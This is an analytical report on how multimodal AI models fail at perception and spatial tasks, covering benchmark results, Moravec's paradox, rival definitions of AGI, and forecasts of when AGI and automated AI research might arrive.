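In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) gave five models human-written captions for the diagrams in physics and geometry problems. With the captions, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed with the diagram, while the four open models solved only 7% to 19% of theirs. In geometry, the five models each solved between 33% and 58% of the problems they had failed.

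Gemini's higher recovery rate doesn't mean that it sees worse than the open models, because a correct caption only helps a model that can do the rest of the problem. The better a model reasons, the more of its failures will look like failures of perception. Low recovery rates are also hard to distinguish from chance. Llama 4 Maverick recovered 7% of its failures in physics, but its overall accuracy fell from 39.2% with diagrams to 38.5% with captions, so it must have failed about as many problems it had previously solved. Human captions are also not always the best descriptions. In geometry, Gemini scored 71.4% with its own captions and 67.0% with the human ones.

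A model's misreading of a picture can also go unnoticed when its answer is right. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) examined the reasoning that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for 150 IQ-test-style problems. Of its correct answers, 29% came with an error about what was in the picture, and only 54.8% were free of errors of any kind. This is one model from 2024, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answers. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a high score on visual puzzles as proof that a model saw them correctly.

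Another method separates the two jobs completely. *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) introduced TRACE, in which a model watches a video of a room and writes down the layout, the camera's path and a list of objects with estimated coordinates. In one version, a second model answers VSI-Bench questions from that text alone, so researchers can replace either model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.3 when it filled both roles, almost the same as the 52.6 it scored directly from the video.

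Replacing Gemini with Qwen2.5-VL-72B in either role lowered the score considerably, and replacing the describer lowered it more than replacing the reasoner. But when the 72B model started in both roles, switching the describer to the 7B version made little difference, while switching the reasoner lowered the score much more. Each comparison therefore shows how two particular models differ, not whether perception or reasoning is the bottleneck in general.

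A model may also see something correctly and then not use it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, on BedBench, a probe could read far more of the colour counts from Qwen's image tokens than Qwen reported. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, found a similar gap without looking inside the model. They asked three sizes of Qwen3.5 to report a count from a picture, and separately to work out what the count would be after two changes described in words.

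| Model size | Correct starting counts | Of those, wrong after the changes | Of those, fixed by supplying the starting count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 104 of 160 | 64 | 35 |
| 9B | 100 of 160 | 50 | 50 |
| 27B | 96 of 160 | 11 | 11 |

The largest model was no better than the smallest at reading the count, but much better at using it. The middle and largest models could carry out all the changes when the whole problem was given in symbols, so their errors didn't come from the arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning, which probably widened the gap, because a model that first writes "five chairs" has given itself the starting count.

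Having the right word somewhere in the prompt isn't enough, either. In a related test on spatial relations, the 9B model was right in 37 of 47 scenes when the prompt gave it the starting relation. When the prompt contained the same word but marked it as irrelevant, the model was right in 9.

### Testing a diagnosis by training

If a model fails because it misreads pictures, training it to read them should improve every task that depends on reading them. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in the Grid* with mazes and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They gave seven models the same boards as images and as text.

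GPT-6.1 solved 61.8% of the Sokoban levels from images and 66.2% from text, so its main difficulty was planning. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, had trouble reading the board. It correctly gave the row and column of a marked cell 83.3% of the time from text but only 23.3% from an image. Printing row and column numbers along the edge of the image raised its accuracy from images to 75.4%, which suggests that it had been miscounting the squares.

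Training only the visual part of this model, on 20,000 questions about what was where on a board, then raised its accuracy at locating cells to 90.8%. Its success rate at Sokoban, when it was shown the updated board every few moves, rose from 5.8% to 20.4%. It also solved 67.1% of mazes in a single attempt, up from 13.8%, without having trained on any. A sibling model learned to locate cells perfectly from the same training but didn't play any better, because it couldn't apply the rules to a board even when the board was given as text. These results are stronger evidence for the diagnosis than a recovery rate, since training based on a wrong diagnosis wouldn't have worked.

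The study also shows why findings about seeing and thinking conflict so often. Suppose a model reads a share *s* of boards well enough, and solves a share *t* of the boards it has read correctly. Its success rate from images is then

$$P = st$$

and perfect reading would add *t*(1 − *s*). If *t* is small, better sight adds little, however bad the sight is. The Qwen model solved 8.9% of Sokoban levels from text in a single attempt and 1.3% from images, a gap of 7.6 points. In mazes with regular updates, the figures were 84.4% and 46.7%, a gap of 37.7 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hard planning hides poor perception. In relative terms the loss was actually greater in Sokoban, where reading from images cost the model about 85% of its successes, compared with 45% in the mazes.

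Sorting failures by hand or by software raises a different problem, because the result depends on the categories. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, asked 522 questions about images and short videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1% right and Astra got 53.6%. Across 25 models, the researchers attributed 53% of failures to perception, 41% to wrong inferences about something not shown, and 5% to faulty reasoning. Inferring a motive is cognition by any ordinary definition, and counting the wrong inferences that way raises cognition's share of failures from 5% to 46%.

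### Four explanations

The supply of labels or checkable answers may explain much of the uneven record in the table, but it also matters whether the labels teach the missing skill. Developers had millions of labelled boxes for object detection and automatic checks for plans and mathematics, but few measured 3D shapes. Supply doesn't explain what happened when Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 8,000 Sokoban levels with correct solutions from a solver. Its success rate stayed about the same with images and fell from 32.4% to 18.7% with text. Simple questions about the board had helped far more than these complete solutions. Kanade and Ganu likewise gained only about 11% from a large set of training examples for basic visual skills.

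The precision a task requires is another candidate. Rasheed and colleagues found the largest gaps where the output had to match a measurement or an original image closely. In restoring damaged photographs, for example, the best general-purpose system scored 17.7 decibels and the specialist 30.7. Because the scale is logarithmic, that 13-decibel gap corresponds to roughly 20 times the squared error. Given one dark photograph of a bowling alley, Astra and its image generator produced a plausible image, but with five pins instead of four.

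Precision may also explain why most models in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) did worse at recognising mathematical symbols than at reasoning with them. A near miss in recognition is wrong, while a model that is reasoning can use context to make up for a misread symbol. But mathematics is a counterexample to this explanation, because a formal proof fails if a single step is wrong, and models have written many that pass. The car wash question needs only "walk" or "drive" as an answer, yet most models in one test got it wrong.

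Similarity to the training data explains why models have trouble with rotated objects and satellite images, and why GPT-4 could plan with blocks but not with the same rules under different names. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) suggests that image generators may also fail when a prompt combines familiar things in ways that rarely occur in natural data. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much harder to explain this way, since it planned almost as well with random names. Familiarity also doesn't guarantee success. Furnished rooms must be among the most common subjects in the training images, yet general-purpose models still misjudge the distances in them.

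The remaining explanation, that a photograph loses information when it flattens a scene, is only partial. The loss limits what anyone can say about distance and hidden surfaces, but a specialist network makes smaller errors with the same kind of photograph, so the loss can't explain that difference. It also can't explain failures on flat drawings, where nothing is hidden. Models following a line across a page still switch to the wrong line at a crossing, even though the whole line is visible.

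Each explanation covers some cases, and several can apply to the same case. Measuring depth is probably so difficult for general-purpose models because accurate labels are scarce, the answer has to be precise, and the photograph doesn't determine the scale.

### Moravec's paradox

Rickard's *Moravec's Paradox* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He explained that natural selection has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless although they are complicated, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because people aren't well adapted to it.

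On this view, it is unsurprising that models produced research mathematics but failed to count coloured blocks. *KidVis* (2026) makes the same connection. It found that models did much worse than people on elementary visual tasks and that performance didn't improve steadily with model size.

The cases fit less closely than they seem to, though. Counting blocks of twelve colours relies partly on an ancient skill, seeing two pictures as views of one solid object, but children have to learn to count. Object detection is certainly ancient, and it was among the first things deep learning did well. The comparison also involves different systems, since an unreleased OpenAI model wrote the mathematics and a small open model has the best block-counting score.

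Developers also put unequal effort into these skills. Companies spent years and a great deal of computing power on mathematics. Qwen got most of the block counts right after training on just 800 objects, which is surprising for a skill that took evolution so long to produce. Perhaps few developers had tried to teach it.

Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox has more to do with what AI researchers value than with any fact about tasks, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026). In his essay of the same title, published by AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the two ratings against each other.

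The results so far allow a crude version for tasks that people find easy. The table lists some on which people score above 93%.

| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading printed text | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| Counting things in images | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | 93.1 | 53.6 |
| Complete colour counts on BedBench | 93.3 | 7.2 |

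Models' scores on these tasks run from 7 to 98, but they should all be low if the paradox held as a rule. Some tasks are also hard for both people and models. In microscopy and pathology, people score 82.0 and the best general-purpose model scores 23.8. These benchmarks aren't a random sample, and several of their designers set out to find weaknesses in models, so the real relationship could be weaker still. The paradox is a useful warning against assuming that tasks that are easy for people must be easy for machines, but it doesn't predict which of those tasks a model will fail.

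Later writers have also widened the principle. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) includes socialising and recognising emotions among the things that are easy for people but hard for computers. Consistent with this, most models did worst on the social questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. But the principle doesn't explain much if any human strength can be added to it after the fact.

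### Interpretation and precise measurement

Rasheed and colleagues propose a different distinction, between "semantic competence" and "perceptual precision". General-purpose models are good at describing what an image means, but worse at measuring or reproducing what is in it.

For vision, this fits the results better than perception versus cognition does. Astra is much better than earlier generalists at finding the object a phrase describes in a 3D scene, but its depth maps are poor. On video, it scored 74.3 to the reference model's 71.5 on questions about what happens, but 84.5 to the specialist's 91.0 on outlining objects from frame to frame. All of these tasks would count at least partly as perception, so the division between perception and cognition can't explain why the results differ.

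The new line has exceptions even within vision. In pathology images, models often measured a cell nucleus adequately, locating it and tracing its outline, but misinterpreted it as the wrong type. Astra scored only 77.0 on visual recognition, which is among the most semantic visual tasks, against 98.9 for people. Models also do badly on the questions about motives in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which require no measurement.

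The proposal explains little outside vision, and Rasheed's team didn't design it to. Formal mathematics is exact, yet it is now among the models' strengths. The failures on trick questions, and on counts that a model had just reported correctly, have more to do with using information than with interpreting or measuring it.

"Perception" and "cognition" are still convenient names for parts of a task, and experiments that separate the two can show a developer what to train. But the terms are a poor guide to what a model will get wrong. The distinction between interpretation and measurement is more useful for predicting where a general-purpose vision model will trail a specialist, if the images are of a familiar kind and the question doesn't depend on what people in the scene are thinking.

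## What the gaps imply for claims that AGI is near

Marcus also drew a conclusion about the future from his division. In the talk that O'Reilly summarised, he told people who feared an AI takeover that "we’re not anywhere near that place", because recognising faces and speech, playing Go and reading scans were all one kind of problem. He didn't set the argument out formally, but it needs three premises:

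1. General intelligence requires perception, common sense, planning, analogy, language and reasoning.
2. Deep learning supplies only perception.
3. Nobody will find a way to supply the rest soon.

The second premise, about what deep learning could learn, has turned out to be false. Deep learning systems now plan, play unfamiliar games and prove theorems, and some of their clearest weaknesses are in perception. But this doesn't show that AGI is near, since an argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion. Marcus was right about the timing, because no system came close to AGI for years after his talk, whatever one thinks of GPT-6 Astra.

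The first premise depends on what counts as general intelligence. People blind from birth are generally intelligent, so sight can't be necessary, although they learn about space through touch and movement. The third premise is about the speed of progress, and a list of missing abilities is weak evidence about that.

### Marcus on GPT-6 Astra

Marcus now makes a different argument. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, posted the day the model was released, Marcus (2026) called it impressive and noted that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He mainly questioned how robust its abilities are. He suspected it would do best where answers can be verified and have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He labelled the post "VERY tentative". In a later post, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he wrote that Astra still falls short of conventional definitions of AGI.

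This position is stronger than the old one, because it fits failures like the car wash question, where models don't apply what they know. It is also harder to test, since people struggle with open-ended tasks too. But Marcus also has a more specific standard. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would manage ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus wrote in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

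gleem's Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces the list of ten tasks. They include following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. They also include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, which almost no one can do, so a system could fail both and still match an ordinary adult. Only the film and video game tasks clearly involve vision, and none of the ten requires measuring a distance or controlling a robot. Brundage could therefore win the bet with a model that is still bad at most of the spatial tasks in this report.

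Marcus also found Astra "extraordinarily vindicating", because it wrote down symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games as it played. He was right that symbols would be useful, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to show whether its engineers built in symbolic machinery, as he had proposed. Marcus himself complained that nobody knows much about how the system works. He doesn't think AGI is impossible. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (December 2025) reported his view that language models will probably never deliver the promised revolution, but that AGI could.

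### The newer argument, about the physical world

Other sceptics accept that language models reason well in some fields but argue that the models don't understand the physical world, and that more training of the same kind won't change this.

Yann LeCun, who introduced convolutional networks, left Meta to found a company that builds world models, which are networks that predict how a situation will change. In September 2026 he told the French magazine Alliancy that language models were not a viable path to human-level intelligence. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* reports that he considers the idea of scaling them up into AGI nonsense. His best-known argument compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, which gives

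$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

That is roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text contains only a small part of what people know about the world.

The comparison shows less than it seems to. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so two million bytes a second may contain very little that is new. Children who are blind from birth receive none of this data and still learn to reason. Many of today's models train on images and video as well as text. LeCun's own alternative also needs much improvement. V-JEPA 2, which follows his design, did only slightly better than guessing at spotting impossible events in the IntPhys 2 benchmark.

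Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, founded World Labs to work on spatial intelligence. In her essay *From Words to Worlds* (November 2025), she argued that people depend on this ability for everyday acts such as parking a car and for scientific work such as Watson and Crick's, who found the structure of DNA by building physical models. She wrote that leading multimodal models rarely did better than chance at estimating distances and sizes or at mentally rotating objects. Li wants models that can generate whole worlds with consistent geometry and predict how an action will change them, but LeCun thinks generating every visible detail wastes effort and prefers to predict a more abstract summary.

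Some of Li's description is out of date. Astra answers questions about the layout of a scene almost as well as people do, though it still misjudges distances badly. So the claim that general-purpose models lack spatial understanding is true for measurement and physical prediction, but mostly false for simple questions about where things are.

The claim that more training won't help is weaker. Qwen learned to count most of BedBench's coloured blocks from 800 examples. A language model can also use a specialist model. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that language is the gateway to ever-broader capacity, partly because models can call on other programs where they are weak. Astra with a depth network attached should measure distances about as well as the network does, but pushing a plug into a socket also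 requires control of force and movement.

### The case that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks arguing that current language models are already generally intelligent. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They reject some requirements that no individual person meets, which Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists as perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design and superhuman ability.

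They judge what is left by behaviour, as people judge each other, using three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery. They hold that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that few people reach the third.

They don't think intelligence requires a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They also don't think intelligence requires independent goals, since an oracle that only answers questions could be intelligent.

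Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough table of stored answers could produce the same behaviour without any intelligence. This is a good objection to judging by behaviour alone, but it has little to do with the gaps in this report, which are failures of behaviour. Daniel Story's objection is more relevant. He wrote that if AGI means doing almost all human cognitive tasks, it is odd to call critics biased for including tasks that involve the body. *Nature*'s four contributors could answer that moving a limb isn't a cognitive task, but that wouldn't cover following a line across a page, which people do by moving only their eyes.

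*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which can differ. A person who can no longer recognise objects by sight after a brain injury is still generally intelligent. David Duffy, another Daily Nous reader, similarly compared language models to patients with neurological deficits. On that view, the failures on BabyVision don't count against general intelligence, but they would matter a great deal to an employer who wanted a system to take over *any* mental task.

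The comment's own account of world models is easier to test. It requires only that a system can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Language models can often do this in text, but they did badly when asked such questions about video, such as whether two objects would touch if one were heavier.

Agüera y Arcas goes further than the *Nature* comment. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality as separate from level of ability, so he considers the first large language models general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator narrow even though it is superhuman. Joscha Bach, a researcher who used the term "AGI" early on, disagrees, and told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading than a person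 does.

### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make AGI measurable by defining it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten domains, worth 10 points each. The domains are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities according to which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

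| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's 4 points for vision are 2 out of 4 for perception and 2 out of 3 for generating images and video. It got nothing for visual reasoning (2 points) or for scanning a complex picture (1 point). Perfect vision would therefore have raised its total only from 57 to 63. The largest gap was in storing new memories, where both models scored zero. (Some spatial ability counts elsewhere. A question about whether the fridge is on the left or the right comes under working memory.)

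Marcus is a co-author. GPT-5 gets full marks in the table for common sense and planning but less than half for vision, which is close to the opposite of what he said in 2016. The common-sense questions are easy, though. One asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and a model could answer that and still recommend walking to the car wash to get a car washed.

The weights matter as much as the scores. A model would lose 3 points for being unable to generate images and video, but only 1 for being unable to plan. One of the example tasks is to produce a video of somebody typing, which few well-educated adults could do. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, but they accept that other choices could be reasonable.

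They also accept that a total can hide a serious failure. A system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{10} x_i\right)^{1/10}$$

A zero in any domain makes *G* zero, so GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 0%. With a single point for memory storage, it would be 49%. Neither way of averaging is obviously right. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes another way to combine the same domain scores.

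The total score also depends on which domains are included. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities that they excluded from the underlying theory's list. If those six had the same weight as the included domains and GPT-5 scored zero on all of them, its total would fall to 36%.

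*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, credits this approach with fixing the domains in advance, so a system can't pass by excelling at a convenient few. But it points out that covering many domains isn't the same as coping with new conditions, which is Marcus's worry about Astra.

Nobody seems to have published a score for Astra on this scale. Memory would probably be the hardest part to grade. OpenAI says that during long sessions in Codex, its coding tool, Astra can keep notes when it fills its context window (the text it can work with at one time) and can search earlier parts of the session. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and external search as workarounds for missing memory. But one of their test questions is whether a system can recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation, which a model could do if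 it kept its notes between conversations. Such a model might get nothing for memory storage or most of the ten points, depending on how a grader treats notes.

### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves open whether physical work counts. Unreliable robots are a major obstacle to AGI if it does, but they hardly matter if only desk work counts.

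On tests that resemble desk work, Astra is still some way from a perfect score. OpenAI reports 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional tasks in real software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's table includes no human scores, so these results can't show whether Astra outperforms people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought Astra qualified as AGI, but he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and under that definition no test result could disprove his claim.

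Hendrycks and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have also considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object to this definition because narrow products such as the iPhone can be worth billions without being intelligent.

AI research is a narrower kind of work than any of these, but automating it may matter more for the future. Some people at AI companies expect AI to take over this research, which consists largely of reading, writing code and analysing results, and requires little vision. If that happened, weak depth perception wouldn't slow progress much at first, and the automated researchers could then work on fixing it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the automation of AI research as a separate milestone that could come before or after AGI.

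OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a chance of about 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system would build its successor without human involvement. Anthropic says that by August its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work and the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. But in an independent test in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions, and the scientists who had posed them rejected both results, although the agents did all the engineering.

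The examples in this report suggest that automated research would close some gaps much faster than others. Qwen's trouble with coloured blocks would be an ideal project, because software can generate as many pictures and correct answers as needed. But even a faster researcher would have to wait for lidar measurements of real scenes and robot tests on real plugs.

### What a gap says about time

A low score doesn't show how long the gap will last. The best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but any prediction that the test would take years to beat was proved wrong within six months.

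Extending a recent trend is no more reliable. The best BabyVision score rose from 49.7% in January 2026 to a self-reported 68.5% in June, and a straight line through those two points reaches the adult score in January 2027. But the gains have been uneven, and models can quickly master the easier half of a test while making almost no progress on the harder half.

Metric depth has no trend to extrapolate, because Rasheed and colleagues measured six general-purpose models only once, in September, and nobody has published comparable scores for earlier ones. Developers may not have tried very hard to improve their models' metric depth estimates. If so, the gap could close quickly once someone does, or closing it could require measured data that nobody has.

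Percentages are also misleading when a task requires great reliability. Suppose a system's failure rate halves every *h* months. To get from a failure rate of *e*₀ to a target *e*, it needs

$$t = h \log_2 \frac{e_0}{e}$$

months. In the robot study, Astra failed at one of 18 attempts to pick up and place a rigid object, or 5.6%. That looks nearly perfect, but a factory might want one failure in 1,000, which is another 5.8 halvings. If each takes four months, the wait is about two years. If each takes a year, it is almost six. Nobody has measured the real rate of improvement, and with 18 trials even the starting point is very uncertain, since the true failure rate could be below 1% or above 25%.

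There is some reason to expect the spatial gaps to last longer than the gaps in mathematics did, because good data costs more and a program can't check the answers as easily. I wouldn't predict when they will close.

### Forecasts and their definitions

Published forecasts for "AGI" differ by about two decades, partly because they are about different things. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and also reports forecasts from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Metaculus, a website that combines public forecasts, has two questions on AGI. The dates below are medians.

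| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a simple Turing test, a Winograd-style test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old Atari game | August 2028 |
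| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and tests of knowledge and programming, and can assemble a model car from instructions | October 2032 |

The institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80%, so dates that allowed for AGI never arriving would be later. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The Metaculus figures are from July, before Astra's release.

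Excluding physical work from the definition doesn't necessarily make the forecasts earlier. The institute's definition excludes it and has the latest dates, while the later Metaculus question requires a robot to build a model car and has a median of 2032. Outperforming nine out of ten professionals in *every* desk job is very hard, and a single occupation that is difficult to automate would delay it. The groups of forecasters also differ, so the definitions may explain only some of the disagreement.

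The detailed conditions of a forecasting question can also affect its date. Winograd schemas and school mathematics are no longer difficult for models. But the first Metaculus question requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten of the relevant mathematics exams, which would be hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet. The date therefore partly reflects when forecasters expect someone to run a test that meets the conditions.

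The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on when AI could replace the programmers at an AI company, and then its researchers. It relies heavily on METR's time horizons, which it estimated in April 2026 were doubling every four to four and a half months. Going from METR's figure of 16 hours to one working month, or about 167 hours, would take 3.4 doublings, which is 14 or 15 months at that pace. A model could therefore complete half of tasks of that length by the summer of 2027.

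This calculation starts from the limit of what METR can measure reliably, and it covers mostly software work. A forecast of this kind could be exactly right about programming and still be almost no help in predicting when a robot will reliably hang a mug on a peg.
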